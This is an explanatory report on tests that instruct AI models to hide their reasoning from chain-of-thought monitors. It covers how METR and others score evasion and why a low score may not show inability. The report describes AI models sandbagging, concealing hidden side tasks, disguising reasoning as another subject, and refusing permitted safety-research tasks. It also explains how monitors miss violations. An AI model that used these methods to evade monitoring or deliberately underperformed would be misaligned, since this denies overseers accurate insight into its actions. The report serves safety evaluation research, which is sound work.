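# Under-elicitation and non-compliance in tests that tell AI models to hide their reasoning

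## How instructed evasion tests work

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write out their reasoning before they answer a question or take an action. AI developers use this text for safety monitoring. A model about to cheat on a task will often write that it intends to, and a second system that reads the text can flag it. This works only as long as models cannot or do not keep such intentions out of the text. To find out whether they can, evaluators run instructed evasion tests, in which they give a model a hidden task, tell it to keep the second system from noticing, and count how often it succeeds. A low count is reassuring if the model tried and failed, but it is very weak evidence of inability if the model never properly tried.

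### Why developers read the reasoning

A model's chain of thought (CoT) is the text it writes while working towards an answer or action. Chains of thought began as a prompting technique, because models solved harder problems when users told them to think step by step. Today's reasoning models do this without being asked, because developers train them to reason at length first, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to a rewarded result. A reasoning model writes its chain of thought in a channel separate from the answer, and the text in that channel is called the reasoning trace. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this training typically rewards the final answer and doesn't grade the trace. A trace can therefore contain things that training would have punished in an answer, such as an intention to misbehave.

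There are two reasons to expect a model's chain of thought to contain something that matters. First, some tasks require it. In the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models, information passes through a fixed number of layers for each piece of text. The model can therefore carry out a long series of steps, each depending on the last, only by writing down intermediate results and reading them back, using the chain of thought as working memory. Second, models tend to think out loud even when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues consider this habit the less robust reason, because a model could learn to override it. But even when a hard task forces the model to write something, the incriminating part of the work may be easy enough to leave unwritten.

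A monitor is a system, usually another language model, that reads a model's reasoning, its actions or both and flags misconduct. The developer can then block the flagged action, replace it with a safer one or pass it to a person. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses CoT monitoring on its frontier models and on agents working inside the company, partly to catch reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the task to get a high score). The company described a larger, four-layer system in October 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the second layer is a model that reviews an agent's recent conversations, reasoning and tool use.

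Developers also rely on this practice in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or deploy. Pachocki (2026), writing with a team at OpenAI in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, calls monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases. Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell from the available evidence what a model is doing. In models awaiting release, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the properties that monitorability depends on. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

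Some monitors see only a model's actions (commands, tool calls and final answers), some see only its reasoning, and some see both. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared these three setups across 13 evaluations and found that monitoring the reasoning was substantially more effective than monitoring actions and answers in almost every setting. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that monitors caught on average 52% of GPT-5's successful hidden tasks without access to its reasoning and 80% with access. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose only from 72% to 78%, though METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning.

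Giving a monitor more text does not always help it catch violations. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports an AISI security simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of violations when it read only the action log and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. OpenAI's published account gives neither the number of cases nor an explanation. Plausible justifications in the reasoning may have led the monitor to flag fewer violations, but that is a guess. A catch rate measured for one combination of model, monitor and visible text does not necessarily hold for another.

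### One test from start to finish

METR's prototype, SHUSHCAST, has the parts that most of these tests share. The model receives an ordinary, visible task, which METR calls the main task, and a hidden side task. It is told to do the side task without alerting a monitor that expects to see only the main task. The six main tasks range from looking up an Austrian election result to finishing an exercise from a machine-learning course. The nine side tasks would take a person between about ten seconds and two hours, and include counting the odd numbers in a short list and installing a software package with a known severe vulnerability. Most side tasks are harmless in themselves, but they stand in for sabotage because, as far as the monitor can tell, nobody requested them.

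The model then works, producing a transcript. Before passing the transcript to the monitor, the evaluators remove the prompt that set the side task, since it would give the answer away. The monitor receives the main task, a description of what to look for and the rest of the transcript, with or without the reasoning trace depending on the condition. The evaluators keep everything the model wrote in the visible channels.

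The monitor estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that the model was pursuing something other than its assigned work. To turn this estimate into a yes or no, evaluators set a cut-off using innocent runs, in which the model had only a main task. METR set the cut-off so that the monitor flagged 5% of those runs. With 120 innocent runs, about six determine the cut-off, so it is imprecise. In the worst cases, METR's uncertainty intervals were around 50 percentage points wide.

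METR's final score, the percent uncaught, is the share of runs in which the model completed the side task and the monitor did not flag it. A model that fails the side task scores the same as one that gets caught, so METR also reports results for completed side tasks only.

Some designs don't need a second task. METR (2025) also used a setup from Google DeepMind in which the model must hide the reasoning behind a difficult answer. If the model can answer without writing out its reasoning, a clean trace shows only that it didn't need to write any. METR therefore started with 546 graduate-level science questions and kept the 152 on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did more than 50% better with a chain of thought than when answering immediately.

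### Recall, false positives and AUROC

Suppose evaluators have collected 100 runs. In 40 of them the model had a side task and completed it, and in the other 60 it had only its ordinary work. The monitor gives the following verdicts (the numbers are invented).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side task completed | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Ordinary work only | 3 | 57 | 60 |

Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of guilty runs that the monitor flags, here 30 out of 40, or 75%. It missed the other ten, so the evasion rate is 25%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent runs that it flags, here 3 out of 60, or 5%. Some researchers instead report the true negative rate, which is 100% minus the false positive rate, or 95% here. Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, multiply the true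 negative rate by recall to get a single score called g-mean².

Neither recall nor the false positive rate means much alone. A monitor that flagged all 100 runs would have perfect recall but be useless. In the example, lowering the cut-off might catch 36 guilty runs instead of 30, but raise 12 false alarms instead of three. Recall would rise from 75% to 90% and the false positive rate from 5% to 20%, with the same monitor and transcripts. Fixing the false positive rate in advance, as METR does, makes recall figures comparable. Yong and colleagues also set the cut-off to give a 5% false positive rate on one batch of innocent runs, but they measure false alarms on a different batch, because the rate on the first is 5% by construction.

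AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a cut-off. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off. AUROC equals the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen guilty run a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen innocent run, with ties counting as half. The example contains 40 × 60 = 2,400 pairs of one guilty and one innocent run. If the guilty run scores higher in 2,160 of them and there are no ties, AUROC is 0.90. Blind guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues report AUROC alongside g-mean² because g-mean² depends on how one tunes the threshold.

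AUROC averages over cut-offs that no developer would use, including those that send half of all innocent traffic to review. A monitor can therefore have a good AUROC and still miss most misconduct at the false positive rate its operator can accept.

### Ability and inclination

Yong and colleagues run the same side tasks once without any instruction to hide reasoning and once with it. What the model leaves out of its reasoning in the first condition reflects its propensity to hide reasoning without being told to, and what it manages to leave out in the second reflects its capability to hide reasoning when it tries.

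Instructed evasion tests are meant to measure capability, so a high evasion score is not evidence that models conceal things in daily use. AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at omitting specified content from their reasoning, but struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news account of the work from 凤凰网, notes that AISI limited this finding to tests with an explicit instruction and gave no figure for how often this happens in practice.

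Evaluators want to measure capability because propensity is a weak basis for a safety argument. Propensity may change with the prompt, further training, or the model's awareness that it is being watched, whereas a model that can't hide its reasoning would fail to do so whatever its aims. But a test can only reveal a real inability if the model makes a serious effort. If the model declines to follow the instruction, the result partly reflects its propensity instead of its ability.

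One way round this is to measure a more innocuous ability. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from early 2026, measures CoT controllability, which is how often a model follows instructions about the form or content of its own reasoning, such as writing only in lower case or avoiding a certain word. None of the 13 models in that study complied more than 15.4% of the time. Avoiding a word is a different task from concealing a plan, and OpenAI describes controllability as a proxy that might overestimate or underestimate the ability in question.

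### Telling a model to hide and training it to

An instruction changes the model's input but not its weights, the numbers that store the abilities it gained in training. The model has to find a way to comply as it responds, usually without feedback on whether the monitor detected the evasion.

Rewarding a model during training for going undetected differs from instructing it to evade a monitor. In training, the monitor's verdict becomes part of the reward, the model makes many attempts, and each adjustment of the weights makes the undetected ways of working more likely. The model can learn to hide its reasoning this way without being told to or planning to. Yong and colleagues list earlier studies in which reasoning became less revealing after optimisation against a monitor or penalties on its content. Developers could also cause this by accident. Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding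 a chain of thought for being short, or free of offensive content, might make it a less faithful record of how the model reached its decision. Guan and colleagues accordingly state that OpenAI aims to avoid strong optimisation pressure directly on chains of thought.

An instructed test measures one model at one point in its development, so it doesn't set an upper limit on what training could produce. Even ordinary training can change the result. In OpenAI's early 2026 study, reinforcement learning on mathematics cut a small open model's controllability by more than a factor of ten. By November, Pachocki was reporting that reinforcement learning can also raise controllability.

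### Which way the errors run

In the earlier example, the monitor missed ten of the 40 guilty runs, so its recall was 75%. If the model could have slipped 25 past the monitor at full effort, recall against that effort would be 15 out of 40, or 37.5%. A developer who gives the model wider access because of the 75% figure is relying on a monitor that would miss more than half of the guilty runs if the model tried its hardest. The opposite mistake, overstating the model's ability, leads to unnecessary precautions. These waste money and time, but they don't lead anyone to trust a monitor that fails when the model makes a full effort.

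Some flaws err in this harmless direction, making evasion look easier than it was. Several of METR's weaker monitors could not process the longest transcripts, and METR scored each such failure as zero suspicion. This affected 23% of runs for GPT-3.5 Turbo. METR was more concerned that it had made no special effort to get the tested models to conceal their reasoning or to perform well on two tasks at once. It thought such effort might improve their performance substantially. Refusals, half-hearted attempts, reasoning that reveals the instruction and lack of practice all lower the evasion score, which makes the monitor look better than it is.

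## Why a low evasion score need not mean inability

An evasion score such as METR's percent uncaught counts only the runs in which the model takes on the hidden task, keeps its plan out of the reasoning and finishes the task, and the monitor fails to catch it. A run that fails at any of these steps usually scores zero, so evaluators cannot tell from the final percentage which step failed.

### The score as a chain of probabilities

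The probability that a run gets through is the product of four conditional probabilities:

P(uncaught) = P(engages) × P(keeps plan out | engages) × P(completes side task | engages, keeps plan out) × P(monitor misses it | all of these)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the last factor is the chance that the monitor misses a run in which the model engaged, did not announce its plan and finished the side task. The formula counts every run in which the model announces its plan as caught. Weak monitors miss some of those runs too, so a measured score can be slightly higher than the product.

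The numbers in the table are invented. It starts with a model that has an 80% chance at each step, then lowers one step at a time to 10%.

| What changes | Engages | Keeps plan out | Completes side task | Monitor misses it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 41% |
| Model usually refuses | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5% |
| Model usually reveals its plan | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5% |
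| Model usually fails the side task | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5% |
| Monitor usually catches it | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 5% |

The bottom row could reassure a developer, because the low score there comes from a good monitor. The model that usually refuses is less reassuring. When it does attempt the task, it evades the monitor 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and anything that stopped the refusals could multiply its score by eight.

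Small shortfalls also compound, since 80% at every step leaves only 41%. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, applies the same calculation to nine aspects of elicitation. If each is at 95% of its best, 63% of the model's capability remains, and at 90% only 39% does. The audit warns that this calculation treats the nine aspects as independent, although they interact in practice.

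Each factor in the chain is conditional on the ones before it, so the factors don't need to be independent. However, predicting the score after one factor is repaired requires assuming that the others stay the same. In the SHUSHCAST tests by METR (2026), OpenAI's o3-pro almost always refused the side tasks that looked most like attacks. On one of those tasks, GPT-5, acting as monitor, caught nearly every successful run. Getting o3-pro to engage would therefore add runs that a strong monitor easily catches, and the score would rise by less than the table suggests.

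### Refusal, half-hearted compliance, narration and lack of practice

A model may score low because it refuses the task. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and an instruction to hide work from an overseer resembles such a request even when the side task is counting odd numbers. Some models refuse even less suspicious work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues observed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused safety-related research tasks.

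Evaluators can easily spot a refusal when the model writes that it won't do the side task. If the model refuses silently, the transcript shows it doing only the main task, as it normally would. A model that overlooked the instruction or found no way to begin would produce much the same transcript, so evaluators can easily record a silent refusal as a lack of skill.

A model that complies half-heartedly does some of what it is told, but less than it could. It may follow only the literal wording of an instruction that conflicts with the rest of its training, or focus on finishing the side task because nothing in the prompt makes concealment seem important. It may also be underperforming on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Typical signs are that the model starts the side task and then drops it, makes one minimal attempt at disguise, or never considers in its reasoning how an action would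 look to the monitor.

Clumsiness looks the same as inability. In one of METR's runs, GPT-5 repeated a conspicuous command and then printed part of the result, which made the side task even more obvious. The model may have been careless or misjudged what would seem suspicious, and we can't tell which from the transcript. Clumsiness is the hardest of the four confounds to diagnose by reading.

Narration means that the model states in its reasoning the instruction or plan it was supposed to hide. METR saw this in nearly every run with reasoning mode on in its 2025 experiments. It thinks this happens because reinforcement learning leads models to think through the plans they receive in a prompt, but gives them no incentive to follow instructions about the reasoning itself. Evaluators can recognize narration by a restatement of the instruction, usually near the start of the trace, that doesn't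 help solve the task.

When a model describes its plan in its reasoning, evaluators can wrongly conclude that it could not carry out the plan without revealing it, and they can also be too reassured. METR warns that models may reveal their plans because the prompt gave them one. A model with subtler goals, or one whose developers had trained its reasoning against a monitor, might not reveal its plans.

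A model may score low through lack of practice if it has the necessary skills but has never had to combine them. Ordinary training seldom requires a model to solve a problem and control the wording of its reasoning at the same time, so it falls back on its usual style. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026), in work published by METR, gives some harmless examples. One model wrote that it should reason in French and then didn't. Another began alternating capital and small letters as instructed, but drifted back to normal writing. Both models had registered the instruction, but an evaluator might mistake their failure to follow it for a hard limit.

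In the same experiments, training on only 240 examples raised four models' average compliance from 2.9% to 8.8% on instructions that were mostly different from those used in training. Nishimura-Gasparian takes this as a sign that the models had the ability before training, though 8.8% is still low.

Some of these failures happen at the first word. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) reports that two open models, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, begin their reasoning with "Okay" almost every time. When an instruction applied from the start of the text, such as writing in capitals, about 98% of failed responses broke it with their first token (a word or part of one). The instruction made a compliant opening more likely, but the probability stayed below 0.25%. When the researchers supplied a single compliant token themselves, compliance with many instructions rose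 substantially, so the models could often keep to a format that they almost never started on their own.

However, models improved comparatively little at leaving out a given word. That instruction is the closest in the study to concealment, so the explanation may not apply to hiding a plan.

One run can contain several of these failures. A model may restate the instruction, object to it and then make a token attempt.

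### What real inability would look like

A model that cannot hide its reasoning will also score low. To separate the explanations, evaluators can remove a suspected obstacle and see whether the score rises. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) formalises this idea for multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, by comparing a model's success on a task when unaided with its success when given correct answers to the steps the task depends on. If success rises, the earlier steps were the obstacle; if not, the model is weak at the task itself. Supplying the correct answer to a step is more informative than selecting runs in which the model got that step right, because those runs may just be easier.

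In an evasion test, evaluators could remove obstacles by using a version of the model that does not refuse, showing it what a serious attempt involves or letting it practise. If the model restates the instruction to hide its reasoning, they could check whether the monitor would still have flagged the run without that restatement. If the score stays low after all of this, inability becomes the better explanation.

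Real inability should also produce some positive evidence. In METR's 2025 experiments, models without a separate reasoning channel had to disguise their work on a science question as work in another subject, such as physics as chemistry. They couldn't evade even monitors weaker than themselves without losing much of their accuracy. As a monitor, the small model GPT-4o-mini achieved an average AUROC of 0.82 against the most effective instructions. A model that barely tried would have kept its accuracy, so the heavy loss suggests that these models were trying and had reached the limit of their ability.

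The pattern of failures across tasks can also help distinguish refusal from inability. Refusals should be more common on tasks that look more suspicious, whereas failures caused by a need to write down intermediate steps should be more common on tasks that require more reasoning.

Yong and colleagues gave a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, extra training in controlling its reasoning, with no examples of evasion. The original model changed relatively little when told to hide its reasoning, which looks like inability. Under the same instruction, the trained version lowered the monitor's average g-mean² to 0.22, compared with 0.94 for the original. The trained version's success on side tasks fell only slightly, so it had not simply abandoned them. But when the hidden task was a competition programming problem, even the trained version remained easy to monitor. The original model's failure to hide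 its reasoning was therefore largely due to its training, while the failure on programming problems looks much more like a real limit on ability.

Improvement after training is ambiguous, because training can create an ability as well as bring out an existing one. The less training it takes, the more likely it is that the model already had the ability. Improvement after Nishimura-Gasparian's 240 examples is therefore better evidence of a latent skill than improvement after the 15,000 that Yong and colleagues used.

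### From "failed when told to" to "cannot"

Many safety cases contain an inability argument, which *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) describes as an argument that a model could not perform a dangerous action even if it were sufficiently motivated and nothing else stood in its way. For hidden reasoning, the argument is that a model able to hide its reasoning would have succeeded in at least some runs, and this model succeeded in none, so it lacks the ability. The logic is valid, but the first premise depends on assumptions about the test. Failure in every run therefore shows only that the model lacks the ability or that one of those assumptions is false.

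A model can score low on a test of an ability it has, as researchers have shown by building models that do so. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) used models that show an ability only when the prompt contains a password, and tested how much of that ability fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) could recover without the password. It also noted that few natural cases of failed elicitation were known at the time.

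*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sets out what an inability argument has to assume. The tasks must cover the relevant abilities and be realistic enough to predict behaviour in use. The evaluators must have elicited performance close to the model's ceiling, or know how to extrapolate to it. The model must also not be sandbagging.

Sandbagging is especially hard to rule out in an evasion test. For most other abilities, evaluators could read the model's reasoning for signs that it was holding back. Balesni and colleagues accept this method only for models that cannot hide or disguise such reasoning, and that ability is what an evasion test is meant to measure. Using the reasoning to confirm that the model tried its best would therefore be circular.

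The main alternative they discuss is to fine-tune the model on examples of the best possible behaviour on nearly identical tasks. A model that has learned to do well on those should find it very hard to fake inability on similar new ones. This works only if the model cannot resist the training, and if the examples are at least as good as its own best work and suit the way it works best. The method is weaker on tasks with a long chain of thought, which include most evasion tests, because the model's own text leads it away from its training examples.

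Less ambitious measures help too. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) recommends documenting the elicitation process, having independent reviewers read the transcripts, and setting conservative thresholds that allow for some ability the test did not bring out.

Even when a model tries its best on every run, the number of runs limits what the test can show about its ability. If the true success rate is p, the chance of K failures in a row is (1 − p)^K. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/K, the bound that *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses. After 128 straight failures, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3%, which matters for an agent that handles thousands of tasks a day. Refused runs should not count towards K. If the model refused 100 of the 128, the bound rises to about 10%.

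*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) goes further, arguing that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation was optimal. In one security benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the flaws of a certain type. With better scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work), it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several. AISI similarly stressed in December 2026 that the results of its own hacking tests show minimum capabilities and not upper limits, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

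Some claims of inability don't need test scores, though. Balesni and colleagues point out that anyone who knows how GPT-2 was built and trained can conclude it cannot process audio. The nearest equivalent for hidden reasoning is a side task with so many dependent steps that the model has to write some of them down.

If test results are the only evidence, a low evasion score reasonably supports a narrow claim of inability, limited to one model, one kind of task and monitor, and roughly the amount of elicitation the evaluators tried. It is much weaker evidence about what the model could do with a motive of its own. Nishimura-Gasparian notes that a model might be able to control its reasoning even if no prompt instruction gets it to, for instance if it were intrinsically motivated to do so.

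The conclusion also goes out of date quickly. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that, for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions about its own reasoning 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. Balesni and colleagues had suggested testing models at regular intervals of general capability, so that an unexpected dip or plateau might expose sandbagging. That check needs a fairly predictable trend, and a jump from 16% to 61% does not look predictable.

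### How an instructed test can overstate the danger

Evaluators can under-elicit the monitor as well as the model it watches, which makes evasion look easier than it is. METR acknowledged that better prompts could have improved its monitors, which often detected odd behaviour but didn't rate it as suspicious enough to flag. GPT-4o, for example, detected an agent running a tool that looks for security holes but judged that this might be part of the main task. Clearer instructions on what to flag might have helped the monitors catch some of these cases.

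The instruction also gives the model a goal that it may not have. Balesni and colleagues break down the risk from scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the developers did not intend, into three factors:

P(unacceptable outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(unacceptable outcome | will scheme)

An instructed test doesn't measure the middle factor, because the evaluators give the model a motive and usually tell it that a monitor is watching. Anyone who reads the score as a forecast of behaviour in ordinary use in effect assumes that this factor equals one.

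Tests of inclination can also overstate how much a model misbehaves. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about how they are being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, since the usual worry is that models behave better when they recognise a test.

CoT controllability is also a doubtful warning sign because a model's average score could rise when it gets better at writing in capitals, which is no threat to a monitor. In a physics evaluation of twelve models, Van Deventer and colleagues found that models better at adding to or restyling their reasoning tended to have higher monitorability (correlations of 0.29 to 0.74), while those better at leaving things out tended to have lower monitorability (−0.55 and −0.37). The sample is small, and the pattern was weaker or mixed in other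 evaluations.

Some side tasks also need no written reasoning. METR found that the side tasks GPT-5 missed as a monitor tended to be ones the agent could mostly do in reasoning the monitor never saw, so the agent only had to slip a short answer into a file. METR doubted that even a very capable monitor could be expected to catch these. Access to the agent's reasoning doesn't help a monitor much when the task needs no written reasoning, so a high evasion score on such tasks is weak evidence that a model could conceal a long, complicated plan.

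That objection is becoming somewhat weaker. Yong and colleagues cite a finding by Gould and colleagues (2026) that the length of task models can handle without a chain of thought has roughly doubled each year. Financial Express reports that some of GPT-6 Astra's successful simulated attacks, at the highest reasoning settings, contained only tool calls and no reasoning, so a monitor that reads only the reasoning would have had nothing to flag.

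## Experiments in which the reasoning announces the instruction

Narration is easier to measure than a silent refusal or a half-hearted attempt because the model writes down the evidence. METR found narration in nearly every run of one experiment in August 2025, which made METR's monitors look extremely good. Later models seem to narrate much less, which affects how far anyone can rely on that experiment and others like it.

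### METR's replication

The original test came from Google DeepMind. As METR describes it, an actor (the model under test) answers a hard question in biology, chemistry or physics while making its reasoning look as if it belongs to another of these subjects. A monitor reads the response and estimates how likely it is to contain reasoning from the concealed subject. DeepMind's two actors, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not evade the monitor without becoming considerably less accurate.

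DeepMind had not released its code, so METR rebuilt the test. The actors were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with disguise instructions that had worked best on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The monitors were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

METR kept 152 questions on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better with written reasoning than without it. DeepMind had filtered more strictly, trying 20 prompts that asked for an immediate answer and counting the best result, which left 59 questions. METR tried only one such prompt, so a better prompt might have let the model answer some of the 152 without written reasoning. The other two actors may also have needed written reasoning on fewer of the questions than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. Both flaws would have made evasion easier, because an actor that needs less reasoning has less to disguise, so they can't explain why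 the monitors did well.

False positives caused more trouble. DeepMind's monitors wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of ordinary runs, in which the actor only had to think step by step. METR's monitors did so much more often, partly because the three sciences overlap. In one ordinary run, the actor was discussing the design of a biology experiment and named two chemicals that biologists use to prepare samples. The monitor reported chemistry reasoning with 75% confidence. METR therefore set a separate cut-off for each monitor, aiming for a false positive rate of 5%. These cut-offs differed considerably, so the same score from two monitors did not mean the same thing.

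The weakest monitor, GPT-4o-mini, had an average AUROC of 0.822, and o3 reached 0.943. These are good results, but monitors at this level could still miss many disguised runs at a strict cut-off. If the monitor's scores for disguised and ordinary runs followed two bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.822 would catch only about 37% of disguised runs at a 5% false positive rate, and one with 0.943 would catch about 72%. Real scores rarely follow such curves, so these percentages are only an illustration.

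The actors did try to hide their reasoning. In METR's published example, Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote a question about magnetism as a chemistry lab procedure, with invented names for the physical quantities. GPT-4o, the monitor, still recognised the physics. METR saw no major difference in monitorability between the Gemini actors and its own actors.

### With reasoning mode on

All of these results come from runs with reasoning mode off. The actor was told to think step by step, and it wrote its chain of thought as part of its ordinary response. The two Claude models can also write a separate reasoning trace first. When METR switched reasoning mode on and let the monitors read both the trace and the answer, the monitors caught the actors nearly every time, because the actors began the trace by stating their plan to disguise the reasoning. METR concluded that the test does not work on reasoning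 models, including o1, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The higher catch rate with reasoning mode on doesn't show that reasoning mode makes models worse at disguise, because the monitor had a different task in each condition. With reasoning mode off, it had to recognise physics in what looked like chemistry, whereas with reasoning mode on, it only had to read a sentence in which the actor said what it was about to do. The near-perfect catch rate with reasoning mode on shows that the actors did not keep the instruction out of their traces, but it is almost no evidence of how well they could have disguised the physics if they had.

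METR's explanation is that training gives models no incentive to follow instructions within the trace, and that the prompt contains a plan that they have learned to think through.

The first part of the explanation can't account for every case. In its later SHUSHCAST tests, METR found that GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often mentioned the side task in their ordinary output. These models have no separate reasoning channel, and their developers do train them to follow instructions in the text they write for users. GPT-4 Turbo ended one run by reporting, in text the observer could read, that it had handled both tasks without alerting the observer. The second part of the explanation fits these cases better, because chat models often restate a request before they start on it, and restating a request to hide something reveals it.

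A monitor may not flag a run even when the model's reasoning announces the instruction. METR's monitors missed an average of 20% of the side tasks GPT-5 completed, even when they could read its trace. In July 2026, METR corrected the missed share from 12% to 20% and the benefit of reading the trace from 58 percentage points to 28.

Because the prompt had supplied the plan, METR did not treat narration as proof that reasoning traces are honest, and it called for future work to use elicitation methods beyond simple prompting. It also mentioned some evidence that models did not always narrate. Models had some ability to keep their use of a clue to the answer out of their traces, but they could not hide reasoning that they needed to solve the problem.

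### The March 2026 benchmark

In March 2026 the evidence still suggested that models had very little control over their reasoning traces. On CoT-Control, the set of over 13,000 tasks used in OpenAI's controllability study, current frontier models followed the instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a higher maximum from the same study, 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI presumably left that model out of the range it reported because the model was no longer current.

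Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also one of the actors in METR's test, where it stated its plan nearly every time. It controlled its reasoning unusually well by the standards of the March study, following a harmless instruction about style in a third of cases, but that evidently did not stop it from announcing an instruction to hide something.

The models understood OpenAI's instruction. They often noted in the trace that they were breaking it, then kept breaking it. The Decoder describes GPT-5.2 using the word "XOR", which it had been told to avoid, remarking on the slip, and then using the word four more times. The same models followed comparable instructions in their final answers between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time. They could evidently write in the required way, but they rarely did so while reasoning, and OpenAI said it did not know why.

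Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised compliance by at most four percentage points. OpenAI welcomed these results and concluded that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time. It described the benchmark as an early warning and promised to report controllability in the system cards of future frontier models. A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a new model and what it found.

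According to The Decoder, stronger models were more likely to write that they had to follow a constraint, even when the instruction forbade them to mention it. The researchers called this "meta-discussion", and a monitor could easily detect it. This was partly why the findings were reassuring, because if the pattern had continued, more capable models would have revealed their instructions more often.

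### From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, published later in 2026, compares that model with GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol on the question-answering part of CoT-Control. It also shows how each model handled two of the instructions at the same reasoning effort.

| Model | Instruction followed, traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens | Told to alternate capital and small letters | Told to think about anything except the question |
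|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | Discussed at length how, or whether, to obey; then reasoned normally and broke the rule | Discussed the instruction at length before solving the problem |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | Was terser and turned mostly to symbols, but still broke the rule | Did the same more briefly |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | Complied from the first word | Described an unrelated scene |

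All three models got the first problem right, and Astra also answered the second correctly. The increase in controllability held across three sets of questions and eight types of instruction. AISI also found it in separate tests, where Astra complied 93% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%.

OpenAI compares traces of similar length because longer ones are harder to control. The 60.9% is therefore not directly comparable with the 0.3% that The Decoder reports from the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The 0.3% is for traces of 10,000 characters, or very roughly 2,500 tokens of English. GPT-5.5's 1.7% is the fairer baseline, and 60.9% is about 36 times as high.

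Comparing traces of similar length is still imperfect. Astra tends to write shorter traces than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so a question on which Astra writes 1,000 tokens is probably harder than one on which Sol does. Astra's advantage in practice may therefore be larger than the percentages indicate, because it can also keep its reasoning short, and control is easier in short traces.

The evidence on narration is weaker than the evidence on controllability. OpenAI presents the two examples as illustrations and doesn't count how often each model discusses its instructions. A model can also break an instruction without mentioning it, so a rise in controllability doesn't necessarily mean a fall in narration. The second example is also a trivia question about who was known by a certain nickname. Answering it takes only recall, so Astra had nothing to work out and could fill its trace with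 scenery.

### Artefact or lasting limit

Announcing the instruction looks much more like a feature of particular models and prompts than a permanent limit. Claude Sonnet 4 began its chemistry disguise immediately with reasoning mode off but stated its plan with reasoning mode on, so it was able to begin without an announcement. The models in the March study could follow instructions in their answers that they did not follow in their reasoning. Astra, a reasoning model like the ones that failed, complied in most cases at moderate length.

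METR explained the narration by pointing to the lack of an incentive to follow instructions in the trace. Astra's result also makes that explanation a weaker reason to expect narration to last. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the content of Astra's reasoning, yet controllability rose during reinforcement learning. If OpenAI is right, a model can learn to control its trace without being directly rewarded for doing so. OpenAI was still investigating the cause when it published the card.

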